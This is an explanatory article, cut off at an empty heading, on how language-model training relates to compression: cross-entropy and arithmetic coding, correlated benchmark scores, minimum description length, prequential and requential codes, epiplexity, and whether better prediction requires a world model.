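# Compression pressure and correlated abilities in language models

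## Predicting text, compressing text, and why test scores rise together

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a passage, it outputs a probability for each piece of text that might come next, and it can produce whole essays by drawing from those probabilities repeatedly. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s run on large language models, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict enormous quantities of text. They do not write separate rules for French, chemistry or Python, yet the trained network has some command of all of them, and a model that outperforms others in one of these subjects usually outperforms them in the rest. One explanation starts from the fact that a program that predicts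 text well can also store it in little space, and adds the claim that the most compact way to store varied text is to reuse the same internal machinery for many subjects.

A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the raw text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. At each training step, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Prediction loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the average number of bits needed to encode each token using the model's probabilities. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of that loss, and lower is better for both measures. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

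Training on raw text alone produces a base model. Most developers then put it through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that gets a high score from a grader or an automatic check. Developers compare the resulting models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark may consist of graduate-level science questions, for example, or tasks to carry out at a computer's command line.

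### Prediction is compression

The connection between predicting text and compressing it was known before neural language models existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and supplied the right letter after every wrong guess. The person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Shannon then wrote out a "reduced text", with a dash for each correct guess and the letter itself for each mistake. An identical twin who made the same guess at every point could restore the original by replacing each dash with that guess, so the sender would not need to send the letters that were guessed correctly. Two copies of a language model running the same calculation can fill these roles because they make the same predictions, which human twins would not do reliably.

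Dashes are a crude code, since they treat a confident guess and a lucky one alike. A model's probabilities allow a finer one. In an ideal code, a token to which the model gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. A certainty costs nothing, a token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Suppose a 12-character text consists of three tokens, and compare two models that read it:

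| | First model: probability | Bits | Better model: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Second token | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Third token | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Whole text | 1/64 | 6 | 1/16 | 4 |

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so the bits needed to encode them add up. The first model has a prediction loss of 2 bits per token and a perplexity of 4, and the better model has a loss of 1.33 bits per token and a perplexity of about 2.5.

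Arithmetic coding comes very close to these totals. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the possible first tokens, giving each a share as wide as its probability. Suppose the actual first token gets the lower half, from 0 to 1/2. The coder divides that half among the possible second tokens in the same way, and the actual one, with probability 1/4, gets a stretch 1/8 wide, perhaps from 1/8 to 1/4. The third token, with probability 1/8, then gets a stretch 1/64 wide, perhaps from 8/64 to 9/64. Written in binary, every number in that last stretch begins 0.001000, and no number elsewhere does, so the six digits 001000 identify this text among all texts of three tokens. The receiver runs the same model and decodes the first token from the fact that the number lies in the lower half. It then uses the model to compute the probabilities of the second token, and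 decodes the remaining tokens in the same way. With the better model, the final stretch is 1/16 wide and four digits are enough.

Interval boundaries rarely fall so neatly. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that rounding adds at most about two bits to the whole text, however many tokens it contains. *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (2026) tested arithmetic coding on five books from Project Gutenberg, using probabilities from the 2019 model GPT-2 and the newer Llama 3.2, and measured "essentially zero overhead" with both. With the same coder, Llama 3.2 needed 38% fewer bits per character than GPT-2, entirely because its predictions were better, but it used about twenty-five times as much computation.

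The average length of the code has two parts. One is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face. Shannon estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for English when the reader has seen about a hundred preceding letters. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each would take 4.76 bits. The other part is the model's excess, the extra bits it needs because its probabilities differ from the true ones, and this is the only part that training can reduce. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) gives an upper bound on the expected code length, which is the entropy plus the model's excess prediction loss plus 2 bits.

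A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If it encodes a text in *L* bits, one can treat 2 to the power −*L* as the probability of that text. To predict the next word, one appends each candidate in turn and measures how much longer the compressed file gets; a word that adds three bits has probability 1/8. Delétang and colleagues used this method to generate text with gzip, a common file-compression program. For any code in a class that includes arithmetic coding, *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* constructs a language model whose loss on each text is no greater than the length of the encoded text.

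Loss per token is awkward for comparing models because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. If a third model split the 12-character text into four tokens and used 6 bits on it, its loss would be 1.5 bits per token against the first model's 2, though the two compress the text equally well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the total number of bits by the number of characters. On that measure, the first model in the table needs 6/12 = 0.5 bits per character and the better one 4/12, or about 0.33. Bits per byte divides by the text's size in bytes instead. Plain English letters take one byte each, so the two measures are nearly equal for English, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which scores models only on how well they compress fresh text, reports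 the ideal code length as a percentage of the uncompressed size. Twelve letters take 96 bits uncompressed, so the two models in the table would score 6.25% and about 4.2%.

Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". The measure is the product of tokens per byte and bits per token. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) calculates it for untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. As the vocabulary grows, tokens per byte fall and bits per token rise, but the two changes do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Tokenizer makers build vocabularies out of frequent strings, so even blind guessing favours ordinary text. Two released tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte before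 any training. Comparisons between models that share a tokenizer avoid this problem, but a small difference between models with different tokenizers may have little to do with what either model learned.

### Other things that go by the name of compression

Engineers also use the word compression when a tokenizer turns a text into fewer units and when they shrink a trained model's weights to save memory. Both practices appeared alongside the coding of text in Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed the entries in *Parameter Golf*. Entrants had ten minutes on eight processors to train a language model, and the model and its training code together had to fit into 16 megabytes. Models were scored by the number of bits per byte they needed to encode unseen web text, and the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058 in six weeks.

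Some of the improvement came from a larger vocabulary. Going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 raised the average token length from about 2.4 bytes to 3.7, so the same text took fewer tokens. If each token had stayed as easy to predict, bits per byte would have dropped by 35%. But longer tokens carry more information and are harder to predict, so the real gain was smaller. Delétang and colleagues likewise found that tokenization does not in general improve the final compression of a text, though it does fit more text into the limited amount a model can read at once. Entrants also stored each weight in six bits instead of the eight used in the starting entry. That freed roughly four megabytes, which they used for wider layers and two additional ones. Rounding the weights doesn't improve prediction in itself, and can harm it if done carelessly, but it made room for a larger model that predicted better.

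The argument about shared abilities concerns only how many bits a model needs to encode a text without loss. A short list of tokens or a small file of weights is not evidence for or against it.

### Why one score predicts another

Language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks in a 6 July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, finding information in long documents, following instructions, and tasks that imitate paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.79. Zhu then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores along which the models differ most, and a single component accounted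 for 79.4% of the variation. Zhu also hid each of the four professional-work benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the model's average on the others. That average alone accounted for about 77% of the variation in the hidden scores.

The share of variance that the first component explains depends on which models and tests are included. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI found only about half in a larger collection with more missing scores. Epoch AI had to estimate those scores, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories,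 a smaller gap than one might have expected.

Some of the correlation arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. As Epoch AI warns, almost any two tests will rank models in the same order if the models range from 2019 to 2025. Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The leading factor's share of common variance (the variation that the benchmarks share, a different quantity from the 79.4%) fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the estimate of that fall is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with no fall at all. It also isn't obvious that the effect should be removed entirely, since release date is a proxy for better data and methods as well as for time. A large common factor remains after the adjustment, but it isn't the only structure in the scores. Zhu could predict the hidden benchmarks slightly better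 from three factors than from one average, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks might rise together. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are independent, and the scores rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for work on each. Benchmark tables would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI did find what it treats as slight evidence for the contingent explanation in a weaker second component, which was only borderline significant. On that component, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as strong at acting as agents on a computer and comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what the company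 was known to be working on.

The answer matters to anyone who wants some abilities to arrive before others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that an international project should hold a monopoly on training large systems that can automate AI research or help to make engineered pathogens. Other developers could still build systems for uses such as cancer screening, and governments would subsidize AI for forecasting, policy analysis and treaty negotiation so that these abilities are available before the dangerous ones. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also describes a particular profile of abilities for AIs that people might one day trust with important work, and asks how to improve it. Such plans assume that developers can raise one ability without raising the rest by nearly as much. That would be impossible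 if the deep explanation were true in its pure form, because an AI that was superb at forecasting wars would also be superb at designing its successor. The contingent explanation allows it, with trade-offs. Forethought lists among the risks that third parties might fine-tune a permitted model into a prohibited one, which would be easy if both kinds of ability depended on the same underlying abilities.

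### The argument from compression

Compression offers a reason why the deep explanation might be true. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Training minimizes code length. The quantity that training pushes down is the number of bits the model needs to encode its text.
2. The shortest code for varied text reuses structure. Invoices, physics problems and computer programs all involve arithmetic, and one general method of adding takes less space than a separate method for each.
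3. Actual training finds such codes, or at least comes near them.
4. The reused structure is what benchmarks test.
5. Once tasks share structure, targeted training cannot separate them.

The first four steps, if true, would explain why scores rise together, but the fifth is also needed to show that a developer can't change one score without changing the others. The fifth could fail if two abilities depend on the same internal component but further training changes only how one of them uses it. The earlier steps can also fail. A network might learn the same rule separately for each language in which it appears. Or it might share a lot of structure, such as grammar, that hardly any benchmark for advanced models tests.

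The premise that training minimizes code length is the most secure of the five because it is nearly true by definition. Developers train a base model to minimize the sum of −log *p* over the tokens of its training text. The length of the text under arithmetic coding is the same sum in base 2, to within two bits of rounding. Training software usually takes the logarithm to base *e*, which only multiplies every loss by the same constant, as Huang and colleagues note. Delétang and colleagues conclude that current training methods have a "maximum-compression objective", even if nobody uses the resulting model to compress files. In their tests, Chinchilla 70B, a model trained mainly on text, reduced small patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the specialized image format PNG. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the specialized audio format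 FLAC.

The equivalence between predicting text and compressing it holds for base models. Post-training pursues other objectives, and Huang and colleagues observe that a fine-tuned model is no longer a general-purpose compressor, because it models answers to queries rather than arbitrary text. Nearly all the systems at the top of leaderboards have been through post-training. Explaining their scores by compression therefore requires assuming that the common factor forms while the base model learns to predict text, and that later training leaves it largely in place. In 2024, Huang and colleagues described it as a common belief that a model acquires its intelligence during base training and that post-training leaves it relatively fixed. That belief is less safe than it was, because developers have since invested heavily in reinforcement learning on specialized tasks.

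The other qualification is that the training loss does not include the bits needed to send the model, although a receiver needs a copy of it to decode the text. Delétang and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for gzip working on the whole file. Adding the weights, at two bytes each, brought the total to 1,408.9%, about fourteen times the original size. Huang and colleagues say that the size of the weights becomes negligible when spread over enough text, and it can be ignored when measuring how well a model predicts. It matters for the claim about reuse, however, because a network with enough weights could in principle memorize its training text and encode it in almost no bits without reusing anything. The information would then be in the weights, which the loss does not count. The case for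 shared structure therefore needs a two-part code, a measure that adds the length of the model to the length of the encoded data.

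## Minimum description length: when one shared model costs less than several separate ones

To add the length of a model to the length of the text it encodes, one first needs a way to measure the length of a model. The most general measure comes from the theory of computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then stops:

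K(*x*) = min { length of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* }

U is a universal computer, which can run any program *p*. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a high complexity, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings. A program in one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching languages changes the complexity of any string by at most the length of the interpreter.

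No procedure can compute K in general, since it would have to determine which of the shorter programs still running will ever stop. The minimum description length principle (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a workable substitute. It considers a chosen set of models instead of all programs, and selects the model H that gives the data D the shortest two-part code:

L(D) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(D | H) ]

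The second term is the code length of the data under the model's probabilities. L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) present the code as a message in which Alice sends Bob the model, then the data encoded with it.

Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on a code for models, and any such code can give short descriptions to only a few of them. At most 2 to the power *k* models can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. This scarcity is also the standard reason for trusting short descriptions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, restate the result: if a rule of *k* bits fits all *n* training examples, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

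(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

If a rule of 1,000 bits fits 100,000 examples, its error rate is below 0.7%, at 95% confidence. There are few rules that short, so a wrong one is very unlikely to fit all the examples by chance. For a rule of a million bits, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

### Compressing two datasets together

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the case for sharing in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He had held the idea since 2016, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. Take two datasets, X and Y, and a very good compressor. Compressing them as one file should take no more bits than compressing each alone, because the compressor can use patterns it has found in X to shorten Y. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity:

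K(X, Y) ≤ K(X) + K(Y) + a small term

The proof is short. Run the shortest program for X, then the shortest program for Y, and spend a few bits on marking where the first one ends. Whatever a better joint program saves is the structure that the two datasets share, which theorists call their algorithmic mutual information:

I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)

Suppose that describing X alone takes 10 million bits, Y alone 4 million, and both together 11 million. X and Y then share 3 million bits, and someone who already has X needs only about 1 million more to describe Y. This additional length is the conditional complexity K(Y | X), the length of the shortest program that prints Y when given X. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that works through the talk, uses the identity K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X), which holds up to a logarithmic term. If X is a large body of raw text and Y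 is a set of exam questions with answers, a low K(Y | X) means that the text contains most of the information needed to describe the answers.

Joint compression is easy to set up for a neural network because the loss on two datasets is the sum of the losses on each, so a developer only has to train one network on both. Sutskever argued that a large network trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, approximates the ideal Kolmogorov compressor. He gave the example of iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model trained only to predict the next pixel of an image, whose internal representations were useful for classifying images. This is good evidence that structure learned from unlabelled data can help with a task the model wasn't trained for. But a program much longer than the shortest one could help too, so the result is only weak evidence that the network came near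 the shortest program.

The inequality does not guarantee any saving, and two unrelated datasets share nothing. A real compressor can also miss structure that two datasets do share. For example, gzip looks back only about 32,000 bytes, so if Y repeats something from further back, gzip encodes it again from scratch. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* notes that someone with unlimited computing power could retrain on all the data for every new task, or search through programs by brute force.

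### An example with four domains

How many bits sharing saves depends on the alternative. Suppose that four domains, say invoices, physics problems, computer programs and recipes, all involve arithmetic. A general arithmetic module takes 1 million bits to describe, and each domain needs a 50,000-bit adapter that converts its notation into one the module can use. One shared module with four adapters takes 1.2 million bits, compared with 4 million for four full copies, one per domain.

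The domains can also be kept separate without full copies, though. Recipes, for example, involve halving and doubling but not logarithms. If a specialized module of 200,000 bits is enough for each domain, four of them take 0.8 million bits, and separate modules give the shorter total description.

| Arrangement | Four domains | Ten domains |
|---|---|---|
| One general module and an adapter for each domain | 1,200,000 bits | 1,500,000 bits |
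| A full copy of the general module for each domain | 4,000,000 bits | 10,000,000 bits |
| A small specialized module for each domain | 800,000 bits | 2,000,000 bits |

The shared module adds a million bits to the code once, then saves 150,000 bits in each domain compared with a specialized module. It therefore makes the total code shorter only if at least seven domains use it. Whether the shortest code for varied text reuses structure thus depends on the size of the shared module, the savings per domain, and the number of domains that use it. Reuse is plausible for grammar or basic arithmetic, which come up nearly everywhere, but much less so for a skill that only three or four kinds of text require.

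So far the example has counted only the bits of the model. Four separate copies of the general module take 2.8 million bits more than the shared arrangement, but each copy can adjust to its own domain and may predict it slightly better. If the four domains together contain a billion characters, the copies repay their extra cost by saving 0.0028 bits per character. With a trillion characters, 0.0000028 would do. Abundant data therefore weakens the case for sharing. Classical statistics gives the same picture. For well-behaved models with *d* parameters, Blier and Ollivier quote a total code length of about

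*n*H + (*d*/2) log₂ *n*

where H is the entropy per example. The bits for the data grow in proportion to *n*, while the bits for each parameter grow only with its logarithm, from about 15 at a billion examples to 20 at a trillion. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind this formula, but the trade-off it describes doesn't depend on them.

One argument for sharing is that many domains are rare. If a domain has only a million characters, replacing its adapter with a full copy of the module adds 950,000 bits, so the copy would have to save 0.95 bits per character. That is close to the whole entropy of English by Shannon's estimate, so no copy could save that much. By the same reasoning, a single model should have separate machinery for common domains, such as Python or English prose, and shared machinery for rare ones, such as Faroese tax law. Another argument is that a network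 has a fixed number of parameters. Even if a second copy saved more bits than it added, it would take up parameters that the network could use for something else.

The figure of 4 million bits assumes a code that writes out every copy in full. The shortest program for the network would store the module once and repeat it three times, so the ideal description of four identical copies is hardly longer than that of one shared module. Yet the two networks would be very different for a developer who wanted to change arithmetic in invoices but not in physics. Description length favours sharing *inside* the network only if the code must describe each copy again. This is usually the case in transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, because each layer has its own weights and the network must store a routine twice to use it at two depths. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025),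 in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, compared codes for transformers and found that if a code doesn't share weights between layers, its description length grows with the number of layers, even if the network computes a simple function.

### What the training loss leaves out

Because the training loss leaves out L(H), memorization can look like compression. Image classifiers can learn every training label even when researchers assign the labels at random. Given the trained weights, the labels take almost no bits to encode. But no code can compress random labels, so the information must have moved into the weights. Blier and Ollivier trained a small network on handwritten digits with an objective that counted the information in the weights. With the true labels, that information made up about half of the final description length. With random labels, the weights ended up with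 no information, and the total description length settled at what guessing would give.

Ordinary training is therefore not MDL by design, although it may still behave as if it favoured shorter models. One possible reason is weight decay, a penalty many developers add that is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Apart from a constant that training cannot change, this penalty matches the number of bits a two-part code would use for the weights if Alice and Bob encoded each one according to a bell curve centred on zero. Four copies of a module add four times as much penalty as one. However, the penalty depends on the size of the weights and not on how much information they hold. A weight of exactly 8 adds 64 times as much as a weight of 1, though both are easy to describe, and an intricate module made of tiny weights adds almost nothing. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* calls weight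 decay "a crude form of bias towards simple programs", which seems about right.

Gradient descent may also favour simple solutions without any penalty. Many settings of a network's weights produce nearly the same predictions. Where a large region of settings does equally well, Alice can give a short description because she needn't specify the weights precisely, and a search that starts at random is more likely to end up there. The local learning coefficient, from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, is lower when more of the nearby settings do about equally well. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that a two-part code exists whose extra cost depends on this coefficient. In experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models, estimates of the coefficient closely tracked how much methods such as rounding could compress the weights. These results link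 simplicity to compressibility in real language models, but they don't establish that training ends up at the simplest solution available.

Shaw and colleagues tested this directly on a small scale with the parity task, which is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They used a compiler to set a transformer's weights so that it followed a short general procedure. They then trained other transformers from random starting weights, including one with the ordinary loss and another with an objective that penalized the description length of the weights, using a code designed to give simple functions short descriptions.

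| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not counted | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Loss plus cost of weights | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Loss plus cost of weights | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The 870-bit solution scored far better on the objective and was the only one that worked on longer strings. Training never found it, and ended with a solution about three thousand times as long. A simpler network on a simpler task failed in the same way, apparently because the code for its weights collapsed early in training into one that could not express the short solution in few bits. Parity is unusually hard for transformers, so the result may overstate the difficulty for ordinary text. But it shows that penalizing duplication does not guarantee that training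 will find the shared solution.

Even a perfect MDL learner might find an unintended rule. Yang, Li and colleagues studied models that solve nested problems by writing out the intermediate steps in one long text. In the training examples, the result of an inner step sometimes equaled the final answer and was still visible, so the model could learn to copy it. Copying is shorter to describe than the real procedure and fits the training data just as well. Models that saw the full text failed on problems only modestly longer than those in training, while models that saw just the current subproblem stayed accurate on much longer ones. A rule that works in four domains may likewise be a shortcut that happens to fit all four.

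### The learning curve as a code

A prequential code avoids the problem of pricing weights by never sending them. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice encodes the first piece of data with the probabilities of the untrained network and sends it. Both then train their networks on that piece in exactly the same way, and she encodes the second piece with the improved network. At the end Bob has all the data and, since he has repeated every step of the training, the trained network too. The total length is

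L_preq = − Σ log₂ *p*ₜ₋₁(*x*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ₋₁ is the model trained on everything before piece *t*. Suppose the data come in five blocks of 1,000 characters, and that the successive models need 4.0, 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1 bits per character. The prequential code takes 13,800 bits. If the final model needs 2.0 bits per character on the same five blocks, the data given that model take 10,000 bits. The remaining 3,800 bits are the regret, the extra cost of not having had the final model from the start. On a graph of loss against data, the regret is the area under the curve and above the final loss.

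Prequential coding can take far fewer bits than sending the weights. Blier and Ollivier encoded the labels of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. Treating the classes as equally likely takes 166,000 bits, and a two-part code that sends each weight as a 32-bit number takes more than 428 million. The prequential code took 45,300, using a network that classified 93% of unseen photographs correctly. A model with many parameters can therefore still give a short description. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out that the prequential code length is still an upper limit, because this is only one way to compress the data and the model together.

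Base models fit this scheme well. In a single pass through the training text, the network predicts each batch before it trains on it, so the sum of the losses in the training log is a prequential code length. Learning the same skill more than once therefore makes the code longer. If learning to add takes a million bits of extra loss, a network that learns it separately for invoices, physics, programs and recipes incurs four million. A network that reuses what it learned in one domain in the next has a lower loss curve.

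But gradient descent does not minimize that sum, because each update lowers the loss on the current batch regardless of the effect on later learning speed. The pressure to reduce the sum comes mostly from people, who compare architectures and settings by the loss they reach on a given budget and keep those that learn fast. This pressure applies fully only to the first pass through the text. When a network trains on the same text repeatedly, its loss falls partly because it has memorized the text, and the sum no longer describes a message that Bob could decode.

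How much the regret reveals about the weights was unclear until recently. Every bit of the prequential code encodes data, and none is set aside for the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a connection. They define the regret as the prequential length minus the code length of the training labels under the final network. When training involves no randomness, the average regret satisfies

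E[regret] ≥ H(θ | X)

where θ stands for the final weights and X for the training inputs. H(θ | X) is the average number of bits Bob would need to identify the weights if he knew the inputs and the training procedure but none of the labels. A small regret therefore guarantees a short description of the weights in this particular sense. The proof requires the final network to fit its training labels well without memorizing them so thoroughly that one could read the labels off the weights. The authors could not verify that condition directly, so they tested a consequence of the theory instead.

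They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, varying the depth, weight decay and other settings. For each network they compared the regret with the generalization gap, the difference between performance on training images and on unseen ones. On CIFAR-10 the linear correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in loss or in errors. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had reached only 0.25 and 0.08. Rank correlations for the regret were somewhat lower, at 0.88 by one common measure and 0.68 by another. The CIFAR-100 networks also gave linear correlations above 0.9. Three of them had a negative regret, which can't be an upper limit on a description length, and all three had learned so little that they misclassified most of their training images.

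These results do not carry over directly to language models. After a single pass, a language model is far from fitting its training text perfectly, because most of the remaining loss comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues name large-scale pretraining as a setting that strains their assumption, and leave transformers and language to future work. The generalization gap to be predicted is also extremely small compared with the other parts of the loss in language models trained for few passes, as Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) note in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. Finally, each classifier had just one task, so a correlation between total complexity and overfitting does not show whether several tasks use the same part of a network.

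A variant of the regret deals better with memorization. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on new examples instead of its loss on the training set:

EDL = L_preq − *n* × (average test loss of the final model)

Suppose a network uses one bit to encode each of 1,000 random yes-or-no labels and then memorizes them all. Its regret is 1,000 bits, since the final network needs no bits to encode the labels it has seen. It still needs at least one bit for each new random label, so its excess description length is at most zero. Excess description length measures only learning that helps with new data. Its expected value is never negative as long as no training step makes predictions on new data worse on average, but it can fall below zero if training continues long after the network starts to overfit.

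Donoway and colleagues intend their measure for fine-tuning, where it could help to tell whether the extra training has taught a model something new or only brought out what it could already do. In the arithmetic example, fine-tuning a base model on invoices should take about 50,000 bits if the model can use its general module there, and closer to a million if it has to build another. That would be a practical but indirect test for shared structure. Their paper consists of proofs and toy models and refers to a companion paper for experiments. They stress that they measure predictive compression, not a model's internal representations. In one of the toy models, a rule that matters only for rare inputs adds very little to the total, so the test would be least sensitive in rare domains, where the case for sharing is strongest.

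Neither subtraction yields an actual code for the model alone. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) constructs one. A "teacher" network learns from real text while a "student" network generates batches of text from its own probabilities. Alice uses the teacher to select one of these batches so that the selection looks like a sample from the teacher, and the student trains on it. She sends Bob only the number of the selected batch. Bob has the same student and the same random seed, so he can regenerate the batch and repeat the training without the teacher or the real text. The number of bits sent at each step is roughly the divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, so the length of the message depends on what the student has yet to learn and not on the randomness of the text.

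With this code, language models trained at the most efficient ratio of size to data take about one bit per parameter, although developers usually store each parameter in 16. Qiu and colleagues remark that developers typically train modern models far short of the information their parameters could hold, and Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues found in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters that the information absorbed grows more slowly than the capacity. This counts against the claim that finite capacity forces a network to share, since a network with spare capacity doesn't have to. Among models with equal loss, the larger ones also had much shorter codes, the opposite of what one would expect if scarcity of parameters were the main source of simplicity. Developers train some small models on far more text than the efficient ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run, and capacity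 probably matters more for those.

### Epiplexity: what a limited learner can extract

Two-part codes also offer a way to compare datasets. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, restrict the choice of models to programs that run within a time limit T. Let P\* be the program that minimizes the two-part code for data X under that limit:

P\* = argmin over P of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

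The length of this program, |P\*|, is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity"), which measures how much structure a learner with that much computing power can find. The other term, E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to such a learner.

The time limit changes the answer drastically. A pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output looks like coin flips to anyone who cannot search through all its possible starting values. Its output has low Kolmogorov complexity, but for a time-limited learner it is almost pure entropy, with almost no epiplexity. A time limit can also make the best program longer. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues trained transformers on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly change between 0 and 1 according to their neighbours. A model that applies the automaton's tiny update rule step by step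 needs to know only that rule. But with little computation, models that predicted the final row directly did better, probably by learning a growing catalogue of moving patterns and the results of their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better and the epiplexity dropped. A learner that is short of computation may therefore do better with many special cases than with one general rule, even if the rule is far shorter. The authors consider this case unusual and expect more computation to generally reveal more structure in natural data.

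The area between the loss curve and the final loss, which is essentially the regret, gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. When networks are compared on the same data, a smaller area means more efficient learning, but when datasets are compared under the same computing budget, a larger area means the network had more to learn. For data whose loss falls as a power law, the epiplexity at unlimited computation grows as the amount of data to the power 1 − β, where β is the rate at which loss falls with data. If β is 0.3, ten times as much text justifies a model with about five times as many bits, which leaves more room for both specialized machinery and general rules.

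The central experiment used records of chess games in two formats. The first gave the moves and then the final position, so a model could work out the position by following the moves. The second gave the position first, so the model had to infer how the game might have led to it. This reversed format was harder to predict and also had higher epiplexity, though only once the models had enough computation to get past surface patterns. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on two new tasks. Although the models trained on the reversed format had predicted their training data less well, they were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. They were no better than the others at finding the best move in chess puzzles.

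At equal computation, web text had more epiplexity than chess records, and both had more than small photographs, in which over 99% of the information was random detail. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers so widely. They also warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any specific task, because it measures how much structure a model has extracted, including structure that is useless for that task. Researchers cannot tell from the number of bits whether the model learned arithmetic once or separately for each kind of text. Finding out requires experiments on the networks themselves.

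## World models: whether better prediction requires knowledge of what the text describes

A model that knows English spelling, grammar and stock phrases can already save most of the bits that prediction will ever save. The remaining savings are harder to achieve because they depend on what a passage is about. If someone in a story puts ice cream in the freezer, both "melt" and "freeze" are grammatical ways to describe what happens to it, and a model needs some knowledge of freezers to favour the right word. Gwern Branwen gives this example in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published after OpenAI released its model GPT-3 in 2020. Branwen argues that once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can lower its loss further only by learning about the things people write about. If so, training should produce general structure that many tasks could share.

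### The last bits of loss

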